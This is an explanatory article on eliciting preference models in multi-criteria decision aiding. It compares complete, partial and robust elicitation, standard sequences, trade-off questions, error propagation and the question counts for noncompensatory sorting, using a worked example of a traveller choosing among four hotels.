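# Eliciting a preference model completely, partially or robustly: what each approach costs in questions, arbitrariness and indecision

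## Preference models and three ways to elicit them

Multi-criteria decision aiding is a branch of operational research that deals with decisions involving conflicting points of view, as when the most comfortable hotel in a city is also a long way from the meeting. Its methods help people choose one option, rank a set of options, or sort options into categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The advice rests on a preference model, a formal rule that ranks or sorts options as a particular person or committee would. The rule has parameters, and their values usually differ between people, even when they use the same kind of rule. Preference elicitation means finding those values by asking questions. An analyst can keep asking until only one model remains, or stop early and decide what to do with all the models that fit the answers.

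### Who supplies what

The decision maker is the person or body whose preferences the model has to represent. Wassila Ouerdane's lecture *The challenges of “intelligent” decision support* gives the examples of a travelling scientist who needs a hotel and a committee that reviews candidates. The analyst is the person or program that asks the questions and builds the model. The analyst knows the mathematics, but the decision maker usually does not. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) treats this as a limit on what an analyst can sensibly ask.

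A criterion, such as price or comfort, is one point of view from which options are scored. With n criteria, an option x is a list of n scores (x1, ..., xn).

For some pairs of options, that list is enough. One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, whatever anyone's preferences among the criteria. Mousseau (2005), in *A general framework for constructive learning preference elicitation*, points out that dominance settles few comparisons when there are many criteria. If scores were independent of one another and never tied, one of two options would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−n), where n is the number of criteria. That is a quarter of all pairs with three criteria and about one pair in 500 with ten. Real criteria often conflict, as comfort and price do, which makes dominance even rarer.

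For every other pair, somebody has to judge whether a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. That judgement can't be derived from facts about the hotels. As Mousseau insists, only the decision maker, or someone who speaks for them, can provide it. An analyst who fills in a missing parameter without consulting them therefore adds a preference to the model that nobody has expressed.

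### The additive value model

The best-known preference model in this field gives each option a total score and compares the totals:

U(x) = u1(x1) + u2(x2) + ... + un(xn)

Here x is at least as good as y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). Each ui is a marginal value function, which turns performance on criterion i into that criterion's part of the total. This is the additive value model, which Ouerdane (2022), in *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions*, calls the flagship of value models. It is a family of rules, with one rule for each choice of the functions ui. Choosing the model fixes only the family, and eliciting it means finding out which members suit the decision maker.

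Because models in this family add up a separate value for each attribute, a shorter commute must be worth the same in a luxurious hotel as in a shabby one. No choice of parameters can represent a traveller who cares about comfort only when the hotel is far from everything else.

The numbers also have no absolute meaning. Adding a constant to one of the functions, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, changes no comparison between options. Ouerdane (2026) remarks in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models* that a value of "0.7 on price" means nothing by itself; people can interpret differences and comparisons. So even the most thorough questioning can determine an additive model only up to such shifting and rescaling.

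The simplest member of the family is the weighted sum, in which every marginal value function is a straight line, ui(xi) = wi·xi. Its only parameters are the weights w1, ..., wn. Requiring them to be non-negative and to sum to 1 fixes the scale.

Although there are so few parameters, Ersek Uyanık and Ouerdane both advise against asking for them directly ("how important is comfort to you, in per cent?"), because the meaning of a weight depends on the model. In a weighted sum, the ratio w1/w2 is the number of points on criterion 2 that make up for one point on criterion 1, so it depends on how the analyst drew up the scales. If commute scores ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the same traveller would need a commute weight one tenth as large relative to the others. Some sorting models instead accept an option if the criteria on which it passes a threshold carry enough weight together, which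 makes a weight more like a number of votes. A decision maker who answers "40%" cannot know which meaning the analyst will give it. Asking the decision maker to choose between options, such as two hotels, avoids the problem.

### From a statement to a constraint

A traveller is choosing among four hotels, each scored from 0 to 10 on three criteria. Higher scores are better on every criterion, so a high price score means a cheap room.

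| Hotel | Comfort | Commute | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 5 | 9 |

No hotel dominates another, so the scores alone settle none of the six pairs. Suppose the analyst uses a weighted sum, and the traveller has said one thing: "P over Q", in the sense that P is at least as good as Q. Then the weights must satisfy

8w1 + 3w2 + 5w3 ≥ 4w1 + 7w2 + 6w3, or 4w1 − 4w2 − w3 ≥ 0.

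The statement about hotels therefore requires weights that make P's four-point lead on comfort outweigh its four-point deficit on commute and its one-point deficit on price.

All the weight vectors together form a triangle, with one corner for each way of giving a single criterion all the weight. The inequality cuts this triangle with a straight line. The part that survives is a smaller triangle with corners (0.2, 0, 0.8), (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its area is 40% of the whole. Each point in it is a compatible model, a setting of all the parameters that agrees with everything the decision maker has said so far; together these points make up the compatible set. (The 40% is an area. It would be a probability only if all weight vectors had been equally likely beforehand, which nobody has claimed.)

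One easy answer has ruled out more than half of the candidates, including equal weights, which an analyst in a hurry might well have picked. Equal weights give Q 5.67 and P only 5.33, but the traveller prefers P to Q.

Each further statement adds an inequality, so the compatible set either shrinks or stays the same. Ouerdane distinguishes three situations that can result, and two of them can arise from a second statement about the hotels. Suppose the traveller adds "R over P". Then 2w2 must be at least 2w1 + 3w3, so w2 is at least as large as w1. The first statement already required w1 to be at least as large as w2, so both statements can hold only if the two weights are equal and price has no weight. Elicitation is then complete because only one compatible model remains, (0.5, 0.5, 0), under which P, Q and R all tie at 5.5.

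If the traveller means that R is strictly better than P, this last point is ruled out too and the compatible set is empty. Ranking R above P and P above Q is coherent, but a weighted sum cannot reproduce it. The analyst can look for the weights that come closest to the statements, or move to a richer model. An additive model with nonlinear marginal value functions works here. Suppose the value of commute rises from 0 to 1 between scores 3 and 5 and stays flat after that, comfort is worth 0 at score 4, 1 at score 6 and 1.2 at score 8, and price adds nothing for these three hotels. R then gets 2, P gets 1.2 and Q gets 1, which matches the traveller's order.

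Far more often, the compatible set contains more than one weight vector. After "P over Q" alone, it contains infinitely many, and they can rank alternatives differently, which may matter to the traveller. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) are both compatible with "P over Q", but P scores 6.4 and S scores 4.6 under the first, while S scores 6.8 and P scores 5.7 under the second.

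### Complete, partial and robust elicitation

Ouerdane's lecture compares three ways of dealing with this and lists a merit and a defect of each. The last column applies them to the hotels.

| Approach | Method | Merit | Defect | With the four hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Measure the model through standard sequences of questions | Unequivocal | Demanding | Keep asking until one weight vector remains |
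| Partial | Learn a model from the decision maker's statements | Efficient | Arbitrary | Pick one weight vector in the triangle |
| Robust | Solve for every possible completion | Cautious | Indecisive | Keep the whole triangle |

In complete elicitation, the analyst plans the questions so that only one model fits the answers, up to a change of scale. In a standard sequence, for instance, the decision maker repeatedly names a performance that would make two options equally good. The traveller's own answers determine what the final model implies about P and S, but giving those answers takes time and patience.

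Partial elicitation fits one model to whatever statements are available. Ersek Uyanık mentions a common way of choosing the model, which is to take parameters somewhere in the middle of the compatible set. This gives a full ranking of the hotels after a single answer, but the order of P and S comes from the rule used to pick the weights, since nothing the traveller has said implies either order.

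Robust elicitation keeps every compatible model and draws only necessary preferences from them, meaning those that hold in all the models. Some weights in the triangle favour P and others favour S, so that pair stays undecided. The conclusions rely only on what the traveller said and on the assumption of a weighted sum, so even these cautious conclusions can be wrong if the weighted sum is the wrong family of models.

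Complete elicitation differs from partial and robust elicitation in how long the questioning lasts. Partial and robust elicitation may start from the same statements and the same compatible set, and differ only in what the analyst concludes from that set. If the answers happen to leave a single compatible model, all three approaches give the same result.

In the table, Ouerdane uses "efficient" to refer to computing. A learned model is a single formula that can score any new hotel, whereas the robust approach has to return to the collected statements for each new conclusion, so its running time depends on how many statements there are. Ersek Uyanık is mainly concerned with questions, and asks whether an efficient strategy should minimise their number, take account of their difficulty, or save computing time. A method can be efficient in one of these senses but not in another. In the hotel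 example, partial and robust elicitation both require one easy comparison, so any advantage of the partial approach lies in computing. Complete elicitation requires many questions, some of them hard, but the finished formula takes almost no computing to apply.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

Specialists disagree about whether any weight vector in the triangle is the correct one. Mousseau describes two extreme positions. Descriptivists hold that the decision maker knows how any two options compare before the first question, and that elicitation measures these preferences without changing them. On this view, weights have correct values, and unstable answers are distortions that the questioning introduces. Constructivists hold that people form most preferences between options only when they have to answer, so a weight is a reasonable working hypothesis. Mousseau thinks most practising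 analysts are somewhere in between.

In *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, Tsoukiàs divides approaches more finely, by how the analyst arrives at a model. The analyst may postulate it from axioms of rational choice, observe it in how other people decide, unveil it in this client, or reach a consensus on it with the client. Only the last is constructive in Tsoukiàs's sense, because the client and analyst still have to work out the problem itself as well as the preferences.

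Ouerdane's 2026 talk takes the constructivist view that preferences have no ground truth to discover. It gives two reasons. The first, that human choices are inconsistent, has experimental support. The second is that theorems of social choice theory show no perfect method exists for combining the preferences of several individuals, which is more relevant to committees than to a lone traveller.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, recount an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues. It compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000 a year. Of 104 people who chose between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people answered a matching question, in which they saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and filled in the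 figure that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete clean-up. The two procedures should in theory give the same result, but an analyst who asked for choices would have fitted noticeably different weights from one who asked similar people for matches.

A descriptivist can reply that a stable preference exists and one of the procedures distorts it. The experiment is consistent with this, but it does not show which procedure distorts the preference, and without knowing that, an analyst can do little with the idea of a true weight.

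The dispute changes what it means to pick one model out of many. If the traveller's preferences already exist, a weight vector from the triangle is an estimate that is right or wrong about P and S, and suitable questions will make it more accurate. If the questions help to form the preferences, there may be no fact about P and S yet, and showing the traveller a ranking with P on top may create one. *Robust Ordinal Regression in Preference Learning and Ranking*, which presents robust methods to machine-learning researchers, accordingly describes elicitation as a mutual learning of the model and the decision maker. According to Mousseau, machine learning treats two models as equivalent if they reproduce the data equally well, whereas in constructive elicitation they are equivalent only if the decision maker considers them so, which rarely happens. If the decision maker prefers one of them,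 that is a reason to continue the discussion. Both camps can call a model compatible, which means only that it fits the statements made so far.

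## Measuring value functions with a standard sequence of questions

Complete elicitation has to end with one model, so its questions must be able to rule out all the others. Asking for more comparisons may not be enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, illustrate the problem with a castaway who wants to measure five rods and has compared them singly and in a few pairs laid end to end. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 agree with every comparison, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. Yet under the first set of lengths, rods 2 and 3 together are exactly as long as rods 1 and 4 together, while under the other set they are longer. The castaway can resolve the ambiguity by choosing one rod as a unit, cutting exact copies of it, and counting how many copies laid end to end match each object.

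Conjoint measurement, a theory that economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s, uses trade-offs to measure criteria such as hotel comfort, which cannot be laid end to end like lengths. An interval on one criterion, such as a $20 price rise, becomes the unit for marking off equal intervals on another.

### Conditions for a unique model

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971) set out the theory in *Foundations of Measurement*, and Keeney and Raiffa (1976) described the questioning for decision analysts in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The conditions concern the traveller's preferences over every possible combination of scores, including combinations that no existing hotel has.

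- The traveller can compare any two hotels, and the comparisons are transitive: if H is at least as good as K and K at least as good as L, then H is at least as good as L.
- Independence: if two hotels share the same scores on some criteria, those shared scores make no difference to which hotel is better. Formally, let (a, z) be a hotel with scores a on one group of criteria and z on the rest. If (a, z) is at least as good as (b, z) for one z, then it is for every z.
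- Restricted solvability: if a hotel would be better than H with one commute and worse than H with another, then some commute makes it exactly as good as H.
- The Archimedean condition: equal steps in value, however small, eventually pass any level on the scale.

If at least three criteria matter to the traveller, these conditions guarantee that an additive value model represents the preferences, and that the model is unique except for the zero of each criterion's value function and the unit they all share. The answers to questions cannot determine these zeros or this unit. If the functions u1, ..., un and v1, ..., vn represent the same preferences, then vi = α·ui + βi for every criterion i, with the same positive α for all criteria.

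When only two criteria matter, the theorem needs one more assumption, the Thomsen condition. If (x1, x2) is as good as (y1, y2), and (y1, z2) is as good as (z1, x2), then (x1, z2) must be as good as (z1, y2). Any additive model satisfies this condition, because writing the first two equivalences as equations, adding them and cancelling the common terms gives the third. With three or more criteria, the condition follows from independence and the other conditions.

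Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between wines depends on the main course. Many specialists attribute such failures to a poor choice of criteria and say the analyst should add whatever is missing, such as how well the dish and the wine go together. This is good advice, but it helps only if the analyst notices the failure in time.

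Solvability applies only where one level is too good and another not good enough, so it does not imply that a high enough profit would make a firm as willing to invest in cocaine as in software. But it does need finely graded scales. On coarse scales, even a full set of comparisons may not determine the value functions. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels on one criterion and two on the other, in which the decision maker has ranked all six combinations. If the worst of the three levels is worth 0 and the best 3, the middle one can be worth 1 or 2 without changing the ranking.

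### A standard sequence of commutes

The analyst chooses a price rise, from $100 to $120 a night, and uses it in every question. One hotel costs $100 and is 60 minutes from the meeting, and another is just as comfortable but costs $120. The analyst asks how short the second commute would have to be for the two hotels to be equally good, and the traveller answers 45 minutes. The analyst then sets the $100 hotel's commute to 45 minutes, asks again, and does the same with the next answer.

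| Commute at $100 | Equally good commute at $120 | Value of the shorter commute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 |
| 45 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 |
| 35 minutes | 28 minutes | 3 |

The values in the last column come from the additive model. The first answer means that

u_price(100) + u_commute(60) = u_price(120) + u_commute(45),

which rearranges to

u_commute(45) − u_commute(60) = u_price(100) − u_price(120).

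The other two answers give equations with the same right-hand side, so the improvements from 60 to 45 minutes, from 45 to 35 and from 35 to 28 are equal in value. If we set the value of a 60-minute commute to 0 and that of the $20 difference to 1, we get the numbers in the table. The analyst doesn't need to know how much $20 matters to the traveller, because it matters equally in all three equations.

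The steps shrink from 15 minutes to 10 and then to 7, so a minute saved is worth more to this traveller when the hotel is already close. An analyst who had assumed a straight line between 60 and 28 minutes would have given the 45-minute commute a value of 1.4 instead of 1.

To extend the scale beyond 60 minutes, the analyst can ask which commute at $100 would be as good as 60 minutes at $120. That commute has a value of −1. A smaller price rise, say from $100 to $110, gives points closer together. Repeating the questions with ever smaller rises would trace the whole curve, but in practice analysts stop after a few points and interpolate.

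The commute can now serve as the yardstick for price. We ask the traveller what price would make a hotel 45 minutes away as good as one 60 minutes away at $120. If the answer is $135, the rise from $120 to $135 reduces value as much as the rise from $100 to $120. We can then check the answers with a comparison that no earlier question made. A hotel at $135 and 35 minutes is two price steps worse and two commute steps better than one at $100 and 60 minutes, so the traveller should find them equally good. A different answer would be evidence of a mistake or of preferences that are not additive.

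In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) suggest another check with longer steps. The price rise that makes up for going from 60 to 35 minutes should also make up for going from 45 to 28. If it doesn't, they would have the analyst show the client the inconsistency and ask them to resolve it.

Answering these questions takes patience, because the traveller has to imagine hotels that don't exist and say exactly when two of them become equally good. Bouyssou and Pirlot regard such judgements of indifference as less firmly established than preferences. They add that decision analysts seldom seem to use standard sequences.

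### Midpoint and trade-off questions

In a midpoint question, the respondent is given both ends of a scale and names the level halfway between them in value. Here, the traveller names the commute time at which the improvement from 60 minutes is as large as the further improvement to 28. The standard sequence places this midpoint between 45 and 35 minutes, at about 40. Halving each half in the same way gives the quarter points, so three questions locate three intermediate levels, and halving again brings the total to seven levels from seven questions.

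With midpoints, the analyst can choose the whole range in advance, whereas nobody knows beforehand where a standard sequence will end. But the traveller has to compare two improvements directly, without a second criterion to measure them against. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider such procedures less firmly grounded in theory, because the axioms concern preferences between options, not how large an improvement feels. An analyst who worries about this can ask the traveller what price rise would just cancel each half of the improvement, and move the midpoint until the two rises are equal.

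Midpoint questions give each criterion a curve with its own unit. The analyst puts the curves on one scale by asking trade-off questions, such as how much extra comfort would make up for a given loss on commute. With n criteria, n − 1 such answers are enough.

Some analysts use trade-off questions without building a model. In an example that Bouyssou and Pirlot retell, a consultant is choosing among five offices. One office is dominated and another nearly so, which leaves three. The consultant judges that another 8% of clients living close to the office would make up for a five-minute longer commute. Going from the lowest level of office services to the middle one is worth $250 a month, dropping from the highest to the middle one would need a rent cut of $100, and 250 more square feet are worth $250. With each answer, the analyst can replace an office with an equally good imaginary one that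 matches its rivals on one more criterion, until one office dominates the rest. Four answers are enough to pick an office, but if another one comes up for rent, the questioning has to start again, whereas a measured value model can score it straight away.

### The four hotels, measured

The hotel scores can come from the same kind of questioning. If each step of the commute sequence counts for two points, 60 minutes scores 3, 45 minutes scores 5 and 35 minutes scores 7. P is then 60 minutes from the meeting, R and S are 45 minutes away and Q is 35. If midpoint questions also produced the comfort and price scores, a point on a given criterion has the same value anywhere on its scale, and the analyst can use a weighted sum.

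Two trade-off answers remain. The traveller says that 4 commute points are worth 2 comfort points, and that 4 price points are also worth 2 comfort points. The commute and price weights must each be half the comfort weight, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The values are

- P: 4 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 6
- Q: 2 + 1.75 + 1.5 = 5.25
- S: 1.5 + 1.25 + 2.25 = 5
- R: 3 + 1.25 + 0.5 = 4.75

All six pairs now have an order, including P and S. We can also use the standard sequence to check the trade-offs. Under these weights, one commute point is worth one price point. A commute step of two points offset the rise from $100 to $120, so that rise should span two points on the price scale.

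This definiteness requires about eleven answers, each an exact quantity: three for the commute sequence, three midpoints each for comfort and price, and two trade-offs.

It also matters whether the answers are right. Suppose the traveller had said that 4 price points are worth a comfort points instead of 2. P beats S by 5 points on comfort, loses by 2 on commute, which are worth 1 comfort point, and loses by 4 on price, which are worth a. The difference in value is therefore

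U(P) − U(S) = w1·(5 − 1 − a) = w1·(4 − a),

where w1 is the weight of comfort. Any answer above 4 puts S first among the four hotels. The traveller's earlier choice of P over Q won't necessarily expose the mistake, since it is consistent with every value of a up to 8. A traveller who carelessly says 5, but on reflection would have said 2, gets the wrong hotel without contradicting anything said before.

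Smaller slips can combine to the same effect. With answers of 3 for commute and 3.75 for price, S comes first, although either change alone would leave P first. The model still produces a complete ranking, as it did with the original answers, and the weights don't show how carefully each question was answered.

### Errors in a chain of answers

Each question in a standard sequence starts from the previous answer, so a mistake carries forward. Suppose 47 minutes, and not 45, would really have made the first two hotels equally good. The 45-minute commute then has a true value of about 1.2, and even if every later answer is perfect, the commutes labelled 2 and 3 are really worth about 2.2 and 3.2. If each answer has its own random error, the errors accumulate. Wakker and Deneffe point out that with independent errors of equal size, the ninth value can be expected to have three times the error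 of the first. (Variances add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum.)

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method applies such sequences to gambles, with the outcomes under two possible events in place of two criteria. In one experiment, 54 students and medical residents imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. The common operation would give them 5 years to live with the first disease and 6 with the second. The new one would give them 2 years with the first and Y with the second. Participants filled in the Y that made the operations equally good, which then replaced the 6 in the next question. The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps widen, as they should if additional years are worth less to people who already expect many.

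The researchers dropped nine of the 54 participants. One could not answer the questions, five gave answers that implied a preference for less over more, and three left questions blank. Wakker and Deneffe put this down partly to the complicated chained design. They lost four more people who found no value large enough for the last answer. A similar experiment about investments began with 42 people and kept 36.

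Sixteen of the 81 people who gave usable answers in the two experiments kept the difference between successive answers constant. Some of them may have valued every additional year or guilder equally, but adding the same number each time is also the least tiring way to complete the questionnaire. An analyst would have the same doubt about a traveller who answers 45, 30 and 15 minutes.

Wakker and Deneffe also compared the sequence with a midpoint question. They asked the same people what certain lifespan would be as good as an even chance of 6 years or their own final answer in the sequence. If people weighed probabilities at face value, this lifespan would be the midpoint in value and equal their second answer. In the life-expectancy experiment, the certain lifespan averaged 15.2 years and the second answer 17.0, a statistically significant difference. In the investment experiment, the two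 methods did not differ significantly. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the gap mainly to the extra appeal of certainty. A standard sequence isn't affected by how people distort probabilities if the distortion is the same in every question, because it then cancels, just as the value of $20 did. Midpoint questions about hotels involve no gambles, so they avoid this bias.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, disputes that errors keep growing along the sequence. If the analyst gives the first point a value of 0 and the last a value of 1, the variance of the i-th of n values is proportional to i(1 − i/n), which is largest in the middle and zero at both ends. This result differs from Wakker and Deneffe's because it treats both ends of the range as known. For the hotels, which result applies depends on how the analyst gets the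 weights. A separate trade-off question about the whole commute range measures that range afresh, but using the $20 rise as the common unit for every criterion carries the accumulated error into the comparison between criteria.

Both results favour short sequences. In Blavatskyy's analysis, the total squared error of a plain sequence grows roughly with the square of the number of points, while with repeated halving it grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Halving is therefore more accurate when the analyst needs many points. The experiments that Blavatskyy surveys used sequences of at most six steps, for which the two methods differ little. In one of them, *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (2000), Bleichrodt and Pinto interviewed 51 economics students individually and went ahead only when a student's explanation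 of a practice answer showed that they had understood. They simulated how mistakes would affect their results under two different assumptions about how people err, and concluded that error propagation was not a problem in their study. This suggests that six steps are safe in careful interviews, but it is little evidence about longer sequences or forms that people fill in alone.

### Why asking for importance goes wrong

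The bias that cancels out in a standard sequence does not cancel out in the trade-offs between criteria. If people give too much weight to whichever criterion they have to state a number for, this affects every step in the commute sequence equally, so the steps remain equal. But the weights come directly from the trade-off answers, so they include the bias. The beach clean-up experiment, in which choosing and matching produced very different preferences, shows how large this kind of bias can be.

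The meaning of a weight depends on the range of the options, as well as on the model and the units, so asking how important each criterion is can't safely replace these awkward questions. Suppose an analyst scores prices from 0 for the most expensive hotel on the list to 1 for the cheapest. If the most expensive hotels drop out and the remaining price range is worth half as much to the traveller, the price weight has to halve relative to the others. But the traveller's attitude to money hasn't changed, so they would naturally give the same answer as before to "how important is price to you?"

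In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges of attributes and found that people changed their weights in the right direction but by too little. On an index where 1 stands for the full adjustment, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. The bias was larger when people stated ratios between weights directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

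Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) had students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, and found that changing the set of alternatives made almost no difference to the weights. They suggest, more charitably, that people already have a plausible range in mind, such as the rents they usually see, and don't revise their weights when the list of alternatives happens to change. If so, an analyst could score each criterion over that imagined range and use the stated weights without adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tested this idea and found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for other ranges.

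Bouyssou and Pirlot write that asking whether one attribute is more important than another in order to set weights "makes no sense." In an additive model, the size of the value intervals already captures whatever "importance" could mean, and trade-off questions measure those intervals. These questions are harder, and their answers are biased too. But "4 price points are worth 2 comfort points" has one definite meaning, so the traveller can reconsider it and the analyst can check it against other answers.

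### Two people who answer anonymously

So far one person has answered every question, but a supermarket that wants to stock products for two groups of customers may receive answers from both without knowing which group gave which. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, ask whether matching questions can still measure both value models exactly. In their example, two drivers see an electric car that costs €30,000 and can travel 200 km on a charge, and say what they would pay if it could travel 400 km. Their anonymous answers are €34,000 and €43,000. Because we don't know who gave which answer to each question, after n questions there can be 2^n ways to divide the answers between the drivers.

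Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions is enough if each marginal value function consists of straight segments whose breakpoints the analyst knows and both people answer without error. Within one segment of each criterion, a person trades the criteria at a constant rate, and at most two questions reveal both people's rates. The names are arbitrary, so the analyst can call either person A at the start. After that, the analyst uses overlapping questions to keep the labels consistent.

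For example, suppose the analyst already knows that a dollar matters three times as much to A at high prices as at low ones, and twice as much to B. Asked what they would pay for a point of comfort, the two people answer $6 and $8 at low prices, and $2 and $4 at high prices. If A had given the $8 answer, A's high-price answer would have been about $2.67, which neither person gave. So A said $6 and then $2, and B said $8 and then $4. Auriau and colleagues' procedure works out who gave which answer as it moves from segment to segment, so the number of possible assignments doesn't multiply. If the two people's rates agree in every segment that the analyst tries, they have the same preferences, and the analyst doesn't need to tell their answers apart.

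The proof covers two people, and the paper leaves the case of larger groups open. It also depends heavily on exact answers. If the high-price answers had been $2.50 and $3.50, neither way of assigning the labels would fit, and the analyst would have to guess which came closer.

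## Measuring a sorting rule completely and counting the questions

Sometimes the traveller only needs to know which hotels are acceptable, not how they rank. A sorting model classifies each hotel without comparing it with the others. An analyst can measure one such model completely using only yes-or-no questions, which are much easier to answer than a question about the exact commute that would make two hotels equally good. But the number of questions becomes a problem once there are more than a few criteria.

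### Thresholds and sufficient coalitions

The noncompensatory sorting model has two kinds of parameters. Each criterion i has a threshold bi, and these thresholds together make up the threshold profile. There is also a family F of sufficient coalitions, which are groups of criteria strong enough to get an option accepted. The model accepts an option x exactly when

{i : xi ≥ bi} ∈ F,

that is, when the criteria on which x reaches the threshold form a sufficient coalition. A sufficient coalition must stay sufficient when it gains a criterion, but F can otherwise be any family. It is therefore enough to list the minimal sufficient coalitions, which become insufficient if they lose any member.

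Suppose the traveller insists on a comfort score of at least 6, and also wants a score of at least 5 on either commute or price. The minimal sufficient coalitions are then {comfort, commute} and {comfort, price}.

| Hotel | Comfort ≥ 6 | Commute ≥ 5 | Price ≥ 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (8, 3, 5) | yes | no | yes | acceptable |
| Q (4, 7, 6) | no | yes | yes | unacceptable |
| R (6, 5, 2) | yes | yes | no | acceptable |
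| S (3, 5, 9) | no | yes | yes | unacceptable |

The model is called noncompensatory because a wide margin on one criterion never makes up for falling short on another. Hotel Q would stay unacceptable even if the room were free. A traveller who sorts like this has different preferences from the one whose weights we measured earlier. Under those weights R had the lowest total of the four, so no cut-off on the total could make R acceptable and Q unacceptable.

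Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, characterised the model by axioms, which are conditions on the sorting itself. Ersek Uyanık relies on this result because it means that only one set of parameters can produce a given sorting, so complete elicitation has a single correct answer. The model is a simplified version of ELECTRE TRI, an older sorting method with many more parameters. ELECTRE TRI has 16 parameters for three criteria and two categories, and Ersek Uyanık knew of no rigorous way to elicit them by direct questioning.

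### Asking about hotels

To find out whether comfort and price form a sufficient coalition, the analyst describes a hotel with the best score on both and the worst score on commute, (10, 0, 10), and asks the traveller, "Would you accept this one?" A yes means the coalition is sufficient, and a no means it isn't. The traveller doesn't need to know about coalitions, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone interprets "weight".

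This works only if the best score on each criterion is good enough and the worst isn't. It also assumes that the traveller has no vetoes, meaning scores so bad that nothing can make up for them. If the traveller turns down (10, 0, 10), comfort and price may not be enough together, or the traveller may refuse any hotel that far away. Ersek Uyanık and Pirlot (2026), in *Eliciting the parameters of the Non Compensatory Sorting model*, point out that raising the commute score until the traveller says yes doesn't settle which, because the score at which the answer changes could be either the threshold or the limit of the veto. Their procedures leave vetoes out.

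### Three criteria, question by question

Three criteria form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. Asking about each one would take eight questions, but many answers imply others. If comfort and price are enough together, then all three criteria are enough too. If commute and price are not enough together, then neither is enough alone.

Ersek Uyanık's most promising procedure uses a graph that links each coalition to those with one fewer criterion. The analyst follows a path from the full set of criteria down to the empty one, asks about the coalition in the middle of the unknown stretch, fills in everything the answer implies, and moves on to the next path. Here the first path runs from all three criteria to commute and price, then to price alone, then to the empty coalition, so the analyst first asks about commute and price.

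| Hotel (comfort, commute, price) | Answer | What the answer also implies |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 10) | no | Commute alone, price alone and the empty coalition are insufficient |
| (10, 0, 10) | yes | All three together are sufficient |
| (10, 0, 0) | no | Nothing new |
| (10, 10, 0) | yes | Nothing new |

Four questions have settled all eight coalitions. A traveller who accepts any hotel that passes on two criteria would have needed six. The number of questions also depends on the order in which the analyst takes the criteria. A traveller who cares only about comfort needs three questions, but one who cares only about price needs six, although the two rules have the same form.

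The analyst then finds the thresholds by repeated halving. Comfort and price form a minimal sufficient coalition, so if the price score stays at 10 and the commute score at 0, comfort alone decides whether the traveller accepts the hotel. The analyst asks about comfort scores of 5 (no), 8 (yes), 7 (yes) and 6 (yes), so the threshold is 6. Finding the commute and price thresholds the same way takes three questions each. On a continuous scale, the analyst stops when the interval is narrow enough. In one of Ersek Uyanık's examples, on a scale from 0 to 100, two answers show that the threshold is above 50 and no higher than 75. A criterion that belongs to no minimal sufficient coalition never affects the result, so it needs no threshold.

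That makes fourteen yes-or-no answers in all, against about eleven exact quantities for the weighted sum.

An efficient procedure can also miss mistakes. The analyst never asks anything that earlier answers already imply, so the fourteen answers can't contradict one another. If the traveller had carelessly said no to the first hotel, the analyst would have ruled out four coalitions and never returned to them. Ersek Uyanık and Pirlot assume that the decision maker answers without error. A real traveller might not, so it would be worth asking another question or two about actual hotels, such as Q, and comparing the answers with the finished model.

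### How the number of questions grows

Thresholds take few questions to find. Each extra criterion adds a few, and doubling the number of levels on a scale adds only one per criterion. The model takes many questions to measure because of the coalitions. The number of possible families of sufficient coalitions follows the Dedekind numbers, which grow extremely fast and pass 2.4 trillion at seven criteria. The table gives the number of questions needed to find the right family, excluding those for the thresholds.

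| Criteria | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Possible families | 6 | 20 | 168 | 7,581 | 7,828,354 |
| Lower limit on the average for any method | 2.58 | 4.32 | 7.39 | 12.89 | 22.90 |
| Average, walking the graph | 2.67 | 4.65 | 8.09 | 15.29 | 27.94 |
| Average, Hansel's method | 2.67 | 4.70 | 7.90 | 14.50 | 25.17 |
| Best possible average | 2.67 | 4.55 | 7.65 | unknown | unknown |
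| Worst case, Hansel's method | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 35 |

Ersek Uyanık obtained the averages for the two methods by running them on every possible family. With six criteria, simulating the graph walk took 24 days. The averages treat all families as equally likely, so they are convenient for comparing methods but don't describe the rules that real people use. The lower limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of families, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate families.

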